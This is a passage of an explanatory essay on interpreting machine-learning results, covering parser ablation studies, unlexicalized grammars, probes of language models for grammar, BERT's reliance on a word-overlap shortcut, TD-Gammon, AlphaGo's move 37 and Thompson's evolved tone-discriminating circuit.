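With a faithful copy, Bikel could repeat Gildea's experiment properly. Removing the word pairs lowered the F-score from 90.01 to 89.72, an even smaller drop than Gildea's. Bikel also counted how often the parser had any word-pair statistics to use. While analysing 1,917 sentences, it looked up the probability of a new word about 219 million times. In 1.49% of these cases, the training text contained the full context, including the head word. In 87.4%, the parser had to fall back on the coarsest estimate. The obvious explanation was that word pairs contributed little because the parser hardly ever had statistics for the relevant ones.

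The choice of head words also mattered less than people had thought. Bikel replaced Collins's carefully adjusted rules for choosing them with crude ones that always picked the leftmost or rightmost part of a given type of phrase, and the parser still scored 88.67.

Individual words helped the parser mainly by predicting structure. After removing the word pairs, Bikel also stopped the head word from influencing what *type* of phrase could come next to it, and the score fell from 89.72 to 88.54, about four times the loss from removing the pairs. Knowing that the verb is "told" is useful because "told" tends to take an object and a clause, whatever words they contain. Charniak's ten-point gain in 1997 was earlier evidence of this, because it came before he added statistics about which words occur together. Collins had also argued, in his thesis and again in 2003, that preferences about structure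 were more than a substitute for missing word statistics.

### What a removal experiment measures

Gildea and Bikel were using one of the most common methods in machine learning, which researchers now usually call *ablation*. They take out a part, train the model again and see how far the score drops. It is a good method, but its results are easy to misread, as some of Collins's own figures show. These F-scores, worked out from the precision and recall he reported, are for versions of his parser with and without subcategorization frames and the two checks on distance:

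| | No distance checks | "Next to the head?" only | Both distance checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without frames | 75.7 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| With frames | 85.9 | 87.7 | 88.8 |

Removing only the frames from the complete parser lowers its score by 0.8 points, and removing only the distance checks lowers it by 2.9. Removing both lowers it by 13.1, so the separate results understate how much the parser depends on them.

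The frames and the distance checks can teach the model much of the same information. For example, a preposition nearly always takes exactly one object. A frame can encode this requirement directly, but the check for adjacency can teach the model almost the same thing. The model learns to expect an object when nothing yet follows the preposition, and to add no further phrases once something does. Collins had added the distance checks first, and he admits that he originally thought the frames were not all that useful. If he had added the frames first, they would have appeared to be worth ten points.

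A second paper by Bikel, *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model* (2004), raised a further problem. A feature may improve a parser only by cancelling the harm done by another feature, in which case we learn little about the feature itself from the improvement. This should matter to a scientist, even if an engineer may not care.

The same paper overturned his explanation for the word pairs. The 1.49% figure covered every analysis the parser considered, most of them bad ones that it soon abandoned. The more important figure is how often the parser could use word pairs in the analyses it finally chose. To measure this, Bikel had the parser analyse the sentences again, allowing only the structures it had picked the first time. It now had word-pair statistics for 28.8% of its look-ups, about 19 times as often as before.

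The parser used word pairs quite often in the analyses that mattered, yet removing them made almost no difference. Bikel suspected that the word-pair statistics were nearly the same as the coarser ones. To check, he used a version of the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which here gives the average number of bits that the head word contributes to predicting the next word.

Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common verbs and that only two nouns can fill a position, each filling it half the time overall. The uncertainty about the noun is then 1 bit. If the nouns split 95:5 with one verb and 5:95 with the other, knowing the verb reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits, a reduction of 0.71. If the splits are 60:40 and 40:60, the uncertainty falls only to 0.97 bits, a reduction of 0.03. A parser that ignored the verb would lose a lot of information about the noun in the first case and almost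 none in the second.

Collins's parser was close to the second case. The median uncertainty about the next word was 3.8 bits, and the head word's median contribution was 0.097 bits. Bikel then deleted every specific distribution that differed too little from its coarser counterpart. This removed 29% of the distributions used to predict new words and smaller shares of other kinds, and the parser was no less accurate.

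This explains the result much better than a shortage of data does, though the shortage may also contribute. The contexts that included a head word had occurred only 4.4 times on average in the training text. At that average count, Collins's formula gives the specific estimate a weight of about 0.3, so the blended distribution has to resemble the coarse one. Bikel showed that the head word helped this trained model very little in predicting the next word. It could still help a model with far more data a good deal, because people plainly use such knowledge.

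Gildea's experiment and Bikel's first one had therefore measured the effect of word pairs about right, but both men gave the wrong reason for it. Removing a part of a model shows how much the score depends on that part, given the rest of the model. To learn why, Bikel had to look at how the intact model used word pairs.

### Better labels instead of more words

Word pairs seemed to contribute so little that other researchers studied how well a parser could do without them. They started with the plain treebank grammar and looked for what was wrong with it.

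*PCFG Models of Linguistic Tree Representations* (Johnson, 1998) attributed the weak performance of treebank grammars to their labels. In such a grammar, the contents of a noun phrase depend only on the label NP, which covers both subjects and objects. But subjects are often single pronouns, and objects seldom are. Johnson used a program to add the label of the phrase above to each label, so that a subject became "NP under S" and an object "NP under VP". He trained the grammar on the relabelled trees and removed the additions from its output before scoring it. Precision rose from 73.5% to 80.0% and recall from 69.7% to 79.2%, though the grammar still had no information about particular words beyond their parts of speech.

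In this case, Johnson could also explain why the change worked. When two prepositional phrases modify the same noun, the Penn Treebank's annotators put them side by side, using the rule NP → NP PP PP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this rule has a probability of 0.005 and the simpler rule NP → NP PP has a probability of 0.1. Applying the simpler rule twice then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the plain grammar ranks that analysis above the correct one, even though no annotator ever drew such a tree. With Johnson's labels, the second use of the rule would have to expand an "NP under NP" in a way that never occurs in the training data, so its probability is zero. Collins had dealt with the same problem by giving the innermost noun phrases their own label.

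Klein and Manning (2003), in *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing*, took this much further. They worked through the treebank's categories by hand, looking for labels that covered things that behave differently. The treebank's tag for prepositions, for example, also covers "while" and "if", which introduce clauses, and "that" in "said that". Klein and Manning split this tag, separated forms of "be" and "have" from other verbs, and marked possessive noun phrases. They used no statistics on nouns, main verbs or other content words beyond the probability of each word given its part of speech. Their grammar scored about 86.3, better than SPATTER and slightly better than Collins's parser of 1996, but about two points below Collins's Model 2. They had chosen each split for a reason they could state and had kept the ones that helped, so they understood their parser fairly well.

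Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, handed the splitting over to a program. It divides every category into two copies that are identical except for small random differences. Training then adjusts the probabilities so that the treebank's trees become as probable as possible, and in doing so it pulls the two copies apart wherever a distinction is useful. Next, the program undoes the half of the splits that contribute least, and starts again. After six rounds it had about a thousand subcategories and an F-score of 90.2, higher than Collins's parser had reached with all its head words:

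| Parser | What it adds to the treebank's categories | F-score, sentences of up to 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain treebank grammar | Nothing | about 73 |
| Klein and Manning | Subcategories chosen by hand | 86.3 |
| Charniak | Head words and word pairs | about 87 |
| Collins, Model 2 | Head words, word pairs, frames and distance | 88.6 |
| Petrov and colleagues | Subcategories found by a program | 90.2 |

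People could recognise many of the subcategories. Among proper nouns, the program had separated months ("Oct.", "Nov."), first names ("John", "Robert"), initials, surnames, and the first and second halves of names such as "New York" and "San Francisco". It had divided pronouns into those that begin a sentence, those that are subjects later in the sentence, and those that are objects, such as "him" and "them". The programmers had not specified months or grammatical case; they had supplied only the trees and the words, and programmed it to make the trees more probable.

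People chose these names afterwards, by reading lists of the most common words in each group. This works well for parts of speech but is harder for the subcategories of verb phrases or clauses, which have no words of their own and differ only in the probabilities of their rules. Another random start can also produce different subcategories that fit the same treebank about as well. Klein and Manning had reasons for their splits before they made them, whereas Petrov and his colleagues had to work out what their more accurate grammar contained.

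### Did the parsers learn grammar?

Some researchers had begun suggesting that probabilistic models like these could help explain how children learn language. In 2008 Fong and Berwick tested this idea in *Treebank Parsing and Knowledge of Language*, mostly using Bikel's copy of Collins's parser. They argued that a good F-score was weak evidence of knowing a language, and looked for specific things that any English speaker knows.

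One test used six arrangements of the same words. An English speaker knows that "Which problem will Bill solve?" is a good question and that "Bill solve which will problem?" is gibberish. The parser gave the gibberish about 36 times the probability of the good question, which ranked fifth of the six. This is less damning than it looks, because the parser is built to choose among analyses of a single sentence, and nothing in its training objective requires good sentences to score higher than bad ones. Fong and Berwick could find no simple relation between the parser's scores and grammaticality. Still, Norvig's much cruder word-sequence model had passed a test of this kind with "colorless green ideas".

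A fairer test looked only at the analysis the parser chose. The word "read" rhymes with "seed" in "The girls will read the paper" and with "bed" in "The girls have read the paper". A parser that identifies the form of the verb can decide between them. Fong and Berwick tried eight sentences on Bikel's parser and on the Berkeley parser, a descendant of Petrov's program. Each got four right, while always guessing the most common form would have got three. Both handled "The girls have read the paper" correctly but failed on "Have the girls read the paper?", where the helping verb has moved to the front. Eight sentences is a small sample, and newspaper reports presumably contain few questions. But a child who knows the statement can understand the question without a large collection of other questions to learn from.

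Fong and Berwick also tested whether the parser could learn languages that people supposedly cannot. They altered the treebank so that in every other sentence the verb came after its object instead of before it, a mixture that no known language uses. After training on this, the parser's F-score fell only from 88.2 to 87.7. When they scrambled the order of other phrases as well, it fell to 87.1. They concluded that the parser learned unnatural languages too easily. The experiment seems too weak to support that conclusion, because the paper's wording suggests that the test sentences were still in normal English order, and so was half of the training text. Fong and Berwick report that a tenth of the usual training text is enough for nearly the same score, so the parser could have done well by learning from the normal half.

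The parser did behave like a person in at least one respect. Collins took an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, "Flip said that Squeaky will do the work yesterday", in which "yesterday" can only sensibly go with "said". Most readers stumble because they first attach it to "do the work". Collins's statistics show the same bias. In the treebank, a phrase like "yesterday" is almost 80 times as likely to attach to "do" in this position as to attach to "said" across another verb. The parser would make the same mistake as the reader, but would not detect it.

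Fong and Berwick's most revealing test began with the sentence "Herman mixed the water with the milk". The parser correctly attached "with the milk" to the verb. When they changed the sentence to "Herman mixed the milk with the water", it attached "with the water" to "the milk", as if the phrase described a kind of milk. They searched the training text and found only one sentence that gave evidence about prepositional phrases after "milk", a report that the Borden company had tested "a milk with 4% butterfat". After they deleted "with 4% butterfat" and retrained the parser on the otherwise unchanged 39,832 sentences, it attached "with the water" to the verb.

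## How did networks trained to predict words learn grammar?

Collins, Charniak and Petrov trained their parsers mainly on treebanks. A *language model* is trained without needing a treebank, on ordinary text, to predict each word from the words before it or around it. Nothing in this objective specifies subjects, verbs or phrases, but language models learned a good deal of grammar from it.

The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" shows how learning to predict words can teach a model grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A model that goes by the nearest noun, "cabinet", will favour "is", and a model that goes by the subject, "keys", will favour "are". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model gives its favoured verb a probability of 0.3 and the other verb 0.03. Training penalises a model by the *surprisal*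 of the word that comes next, which is log₂(1/p) if the model gave that word probability p. When the next word is "are", the penalty is 5.1 bits for the model that goes by the nearest noun and 1.7 bits for the one that goes by the subject. Training therefore favours anything that helps a model find the subject, even though nobody has defined "subject" for it.

The average advantage is small, however. In 95% of cases in Wikipedia, no noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, according to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018). The two models do equally well on those, so an advantage of 3.3 bits in the other 5% averages less than 0.2 bits per verb. It was not obvious that training would pick up such a small difference.

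Grammar can also help a model predict what comes in the next sentence. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The chef will probably buy ingredients and go back to the restaurant next. A model that misread the words "the store was out of food" as a clause would instead expect the chef to try another store.

### Word classes from word order

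Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave an early demonstration with a small *recurrent network*, one that feeds its own earlier activity back into itself. The network received one item at a time and predicted the next. Its middle layer combined each item with a copy of the layer's values from the previous step, which served as a memory.

In one experiment, Elman joined 200 simple sentences into a string of 4,963 letters with no spaces. After training, the network's error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on. Someone with only a graph of the errors could have guessed fairly well where the words began.

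In another experiment, Elman trained a network on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", made from a vocabulary of 29 words. He represented each word by 30 zeros and a single 1, which was in a different position for each word, so the input for "cat" was no more like the input for "dog" than like the input for "smash". The network could not predict the next word with certainty, but its outputs came close to how often each possible word actually came next. Elman then averaged the values of the 150 middle units for each word and used a program to group words with similar averages. The words fell into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided according to whether they took an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with further groups for people, large animals, small animals, food and breakable things.

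Elman had generated the sentences from templates with slots such as "human noun" and "food noun", so the network recovered classes that a person had built into the text. In a footnote, Elman passed on a warning from Tony Plate that the averaging might produce such groups even without learning, since words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Elman replied that researchers should check the groups using individual occurrences of words. Still, word order alone carried enough information to infer the classes in this tiny language, whereas some people had thought a learner would also need a lot of innate knowledge.

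### A translation network learns to parse

Twenty-five years later, expectations were still mixed. Christopher Manning, who had split the treebank's categories by hand with Dan Klein, discussed deep learning (training networks with many layers) in a December 2015 essay, reprinted as Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017). He wrote that it had cut errors dramatically in speech and image recognition, but that its gains in higher-level language tasks had been "more modest". He thought those gains could easily stay modest, because dramatic ones might only be possible in signal processing.

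In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) took a general network for translating between languages and trained it to "translate" sentences into their parse trees. They wrote each tree as a string of labels and brackets, with an X for each word, so "Print the file" becomes something like (S (VP X (NP X X))). The network read the sentence and then produced the string one symbol at a time. It had no built-in grammar rules, not even one requiring it to close the brackets it opened.

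A plain version of the network, trained on the usual 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, had an F-score below 70. The researchers then used the Berkeley parser to analyse about 7 million sentences from the web, and trained the network on the output. To their surprise, it scored 90.5, matching the Berkeley parser. They also added *attention*, which lets the network compute a new weighted average of the input words' vectors before it produces each symbol. With attention, 40,000 sentences were enough for a score of 88.3, and only 25 of 1,700 test trees had mismatched brackets.

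Their best single network, trained on 11 million sentences that two existing parsers had analysed identically, scored 92.5, compared with the previous record of 92.4. Manning could fairly call that modest, but the earlier records belonged to programs that people had designed for parsing, while this network's design could also have been used to translate French. Like Magerman, its builders found that it did better with less information. Removing the parts of speech from the training trees raised the score by about a point, although they help ordinary parsers. Researchers are still developing the approach, and *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026) starts from networks that have already learned from large amounts of text.

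But Vinyals and colleagues had trained their network on parse trees. To find out what networks learn about grammar from predicting words alone, researchers needed a way to test models that had never been given such trees.

### Testing agreement

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a network could tell if a verb should be singular or plural from the words before it. (An LSTM is a recurrent network with a better memory than Elman's.) They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and cut each one off before the verb. They paid special attention to *attractors*, nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are".

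They trained one small network directly on this task, and another only to predict the next word. For the latter, they compared the probabilities of the two forms of the verb, such as "write" and "writes". They also tested a Google language model with about a billion parameters, on smaller samples of the sentences. These were the error rates:

| Network | All sentences | One attractor | Four attractors |
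|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on singular or plural | 0.83% | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| Same, but given only the common nouns | 4.2% | about 46% | up to 84% |
| Small language model | 6.78% | 32.6% | worse than chance |
| Google's language model | not tested | 28.5% | worse than always choosing the singular |

The first column is nearly useless as a test of grammar because most sentences are easy. Even a network that received only a list of nouns got about 96% of the verbs right. Only the sentences with attractors showed that the network with direct training had learned much more than the nouns-only network. Even so, the directly trained network's error rate reached 25% on sentences like "The landmarks this article lists here are…", where no "that" marks the start of the clause "this article lists here".

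Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach a network this kind of agreement. They doubted that more data would help, since Google's model had already trained on several hundred times as much as their directly trained network. The need for direct training made such networks less plausible as models of how children learn, because nobody tells a child whether each upcoming verb will be singular or plural.

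The conclusion lasted about two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski, Linzen and colleagues trained recurrent networks only to predict words in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. The networks handled long-distance agreement reliably, even in nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning doesn't help. In Italian, they did nearly as well as people. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) notes that they also did well on other kinds of agreement, such as between adjectives and nouns.

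The 2016 measurements were probably right for the networks concerned, but Linzen and colleagues drew a conclusion about the training objective from only two networks trained on it. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* reports that the later networks still made errors about ten times as often with four attractors as with none. It also reports that success on the hard sentences did not correlate with better prediction of ordinary ones, which is expected because grammar contributes so little to the average score.

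Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, applied the same idea to more of English, using GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. They compared the surprisal of the same words in two contexts. For example, a full stop should be more surprising after "As the doctor studied the book" than after "The doctor studied the book", because a sentence that opens with an "as" clause needs another clause. For GPT-2, the full stop was more surprising in 95.7% of their examples. Sentences like "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated" should also be less surprising than versions with the last two verbs swapped, and they were 85.7% of the time. GPT-2 did poorly on sentences like "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", in which one "what" is the object of two verbs.

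These older results show that prediction can teach a model a lot of grammar, but GPT-2's failures don't indicate how the language models of 2026 fail. Its successes don't settle the old argument about how children learn grammar either. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's training text, about 8 billion words and word fragments, amounts to some eight human lifetimes of language. They also argue that a trained network is no more a theory of language than a human brain is, which is close to what Chomsky said about statistical models.

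### A unit for sentiment

Tests like these examine only a network's output. Linzen and colleagues also looked at the 50 units inside their network and found one that tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. When the word "that" introduced a new clause, the unit switched to tracking the new clause's subject, though it gradually lost this information in longer clauses.

A more famous discovery of this kind concerned sentiment rather than grammar. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network at OpenAI to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to the values of the network's 4,096 units to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one alone was enough to classify 92.30% of a set of film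 reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096.

The researchers wrote in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that they were "very surprised" that a unit in their network had learned to track sentiment. In hindsight, it makes sense that tracking tone helps predict the next characters, because someone who has been complaining for three sentences will probably go on complaining. When the researchers held the unit's value at positive, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they held it at negative, it generated mostly unfavourable ones.

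Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that by refitting the classifier without the unit. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on another set of reviews it rose slightly. There, a hundred units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment unit. Although that unit was nearly sufficient by itself, the classifier didn't need it, because the network had stored the same information many times over. Collins's parser had a similar redundancy, since it could learn about objects from either frames or distance checks.

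Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier, though, not from the network, so they did not show that the network could write consistent reviews without it. They also found a weakness in using the network's final state to judge a whole review. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of short test reviews, accuracy on one set dropped from about 92% to 52%, little better than chance.

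### Finding trees in the numbers

Grammar is harder to look for than sentiment because a sentence's grammatical tree is a set of relations among all its words, and no single unit could hold it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, studied ELMo, a recurrent language model, and BERT, a Google model trained mainly to fill in missing words. Both models turn each word of a sentence into a *vector*, a list of about a thousand numbers that depends on the word and those around it. The researchers looked for the tree in the distances between these vectors.

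They used *dependency trees*, which link each word to the word it depends on. Ignoring "the", the phrase "the keys to the cabinet are" has the links are–keys, keys–to and to–cabinet. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "are" is 1 from "keys" and 3 from "cabinet", even though "cabinet" is right next to "are" in the sentence.

A tree like this fits neatly into space if each link runs in a new direction, at right angles to the others:

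- are: (0, 0, 0)
- keys: (1, 0, 0)
- to: (1, 1, 0)
- cabinet: (1, 1, 1)

The *squared* distance from "are" to "keys" is 1, and from "are" to "cabinet" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, by Pythagoras's theorem. The squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning asked whether the models' vectors contain something like this arrangement, mixed in with everything else they represent.

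They looked for it with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen property from another model's internal activity. Theirs worked like this:

1. Run a sentence through the language model, without changing the model, and record the vector h for each word.
2. Multiply each vector by a matrix B. This is a *linear map*, so it can rotate, stretch or flatten the space, but it can't do anything more complicated.
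3. For every pair of words, compute the squared distance between the results, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².
4. Adjust B to make the squared distances match the distances in the treebank's trees as closely as possible. The error for a sentence of n words is the sum of |tree distance − squared distance| over all pairs, divided by n².
5. On new sentences, keep B fixed and join up the words using the links with the smallest total distance. Then count how many of the treebank's links appear.

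A single B has to work for every sentence. The results were:

| Source of the links | Links correct |
|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next, with no probe | 48.9% |
| Probe on ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context | 26.8% |
| Probe on those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| Probe on ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A second probe estimated each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. It found the top word in about 90% of sentences for BERT-large and 64% for the untrained layer. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the trees, so the relevant part of the space was fairly small.

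### Did the model learn grammar, or did the probe?

The untrained layer is good evidence that the language model learned something about parsing, and that the probe didn't learn it all from the trees Hewitt and Manning trained it on. With the same probe and the same trees, the untrained layer scored 17 points lower than ELMo's first layer, and the difference has to come from ELMo's training. But a probe can get nearly 60% of the links from a layer that has learned nothing, so 82.5% is less impressive than it looks.

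Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check. Suppose that a probe identifies parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. They trained the same sort of probe on a *control task*, in which each word has a part of speech chosen at random, so that "keys" might always count as an adverb. Grammar cannot help with this. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary label. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*:

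| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 middle units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 middle units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 middle units can memorise nearly anything, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% score. Fong and Berwick had tried to make a similar point by training a parser on scrambled English, arguing that success means less if the learner would also have succeeded on nonsense.

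The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes found parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to identify. They tested ordinary classifiers rather than the structural probe, but their results support Hewitt and Manning's decision to keep that probe linear.

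Control tasks cannot show that a language model *uses* what a probe finds, so researchers have to test this by changing the model's internal activity and seeing what happens to its output, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment unit.

### Right answers without the grammar

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a model that very probably had grammatical information but did not use it. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. After further training on 392,702 examples of the task, the model, BERT, got 84% right on the standard test.

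McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives right answers on the available data but fails elsewhere. A model could answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it. So they used templates to generate 30,000 new examples, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them.

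On a test of whether one sentence implies another, BERT and three other models nearly always answered yes. Where the right answer was no, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%. BERT got none of the examples like "The doctor saw the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer saw the doctor", right. Yet it had done well on agreement tests, which require a model to tell subjects from objects. Its further training had done little to make it use that knowledge for this task. Untrained volunteers also found the examples hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no.

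McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to the training data for BERT, an old model, which then did very well on the new test. Its score on the standard test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone relying on that test would have missed both the fault and the repair. The repair was also incomplete. When they left out the passive sentences for which the right answer was yes, but kept those for which it was no, BERT got every sentence of the omitted kind wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive sentence means the answer is no.

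## What unexpected results have other fields seen?

BERT earned one good score largely through a shortcut and another through something much closer to grammar. Programs trained to play games, design circuits and read medical images have also produced both kinds of result, sometimes finding something real that experts had missed and sometimes a quirk in the data or the scoring rule. Researchers still disagree about which of these explains one of the best-known findings, on X-rays.

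### Backgammon from random play

In 1989 Neurogammon, a neural network, won the backgammon championship at the International Computer Olympiad. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained it on records of expert games and had given it hand-designed features that encoded experts' concepts. His next program, TD-Gammon, used no expert games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network started from random weights, chose the moves for both sides, and learned from the results.

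As in Samuel's checkers program, the error signal is the difference between one estimate and the next. If the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning, and a 0.58 chance one move later, training changes the weights to make the earlier estimate a little higher. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. The rule is:

change in weights = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

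Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and ∇Yₖ lists how much the estimate at step k would change if each weight went up slightly. The small constant α keeps the changes gradual, and λ sets how far back a correction reaches. If λ is 0.5, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that a quarter.

In the first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers at each location. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit the opponent's exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 middle units played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro called it "rather surprising" that the network learned much at all. The approach had looked unpromising because two random players can take thousands of moves to finish a game that people finish in 50 or 60, and most of those moves are meaningless.

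When Gerald Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to TD-Gammon, it played better than every earlier backgammon program. In 1991 it lost by 13 points over 51 games against three strong players, and a later version lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

TD-Gammon also changed how people open a game of backgammon. For about 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had nearly always used the 1 to "slot", moving one checker to a valuable point where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" the two checkers at the far end of the board higher. After Robertie published its analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting and won, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

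The published analysis was a *rollout*, in which a program plays out each option thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides in its own rollouts, so they could have repeated its mistakes. The tournament results are therefore useful as separate evidence. Later, stronger programs rate slotting with a 2-1 about equal to splitting, so the experts may have overcorrected on that roll.

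Tesauro could explain part of the program's success. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should have ruined its play, because the difference between a good move and a bad one is often smaller than that. But the positions it had to choose among differed by only one move, so it made nearly the same error on all of them. If the true values of two moves are 0.30 and 0.27, estimates of 0.42 and 0.39 still put them in the right order. The dice also helped by forcing the program into positions that it might otherwise never have reached when playing against itself. These reasons explain why training could work, but not what is wrong with slotting.

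### Move 37

Tesauro guessed that his approach would have more trouble with Go, where the value of a stone depends heavily on the stones around it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo's design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. One network learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict a strong player's move. Another learned from self-play to estimate the chance of winning from a position. During a game, the program searched possible continuations, starting with moves to which the first network gave high probabilities and evaluating the resulting positions partly with the second network's estimates. It chose moves to increase its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

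DeepMind expected AlphaGo to play well against Lee Sedol, since it had already beaten the European champion 5–0, but hardly anyone expected move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players were traditionally taught that this gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side, and some commentators at first took it for a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move because the stone proved useful as the fighting spread towards the centre.

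DeepMind's engineers could look up one part of the explanation. The network trained on human games had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo was not copying anyone. The search had looked beyond that low probability and found that the move led to positions with good estimates. Why those estimates were good is a harder question. The professionals worked out their explanation from the board, and it may or may not correspond to anything in the network. (Researchers have since tried to extract concepts directly from chess programs.)

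In the fourth game, Lee played a move, the 78th, that AlphaGo's network also gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo responded badly and, for several more moves, still estimated that it was likely to win. It lost that game but won the match 4–1. Knowing that AlphaGo was strong gave its makers little idea of where it was weak.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted to see what would happen if he designed a circuit without the rules engineers follow to keep circuits understandable. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), he used a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by software. A string of 1,800 bits set the 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage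 for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while one tone repeats every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than the response time of its parts. Many people thought this was impossible.

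Instead of adjusting weights, Thompson used artificial evolution:

1. Start with 50 random strings of bits.
2. Load each into the real chip, play it five bursts of each tone in random order, and score it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 by combining and slightly altering strings, with better ones more likely to be parents.
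4. Repeat.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked nearly perfect, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two or three weeks.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value and keeping it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them made the circuit work much worse, although none of its neighbours used its output as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

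Thompson had expected evolution to use physical effects that designers avoid, and had set up the experiment to allow it, but he could not have predicted these particular effects. They also made the circuit sensitive to temperature and location. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures it had experienced during evolution, but failed to give steady outputs when he warmed it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. So some of what the population had learned about telling tones apart also worked elsewhere on the chip, though much of it was specific to the original location.

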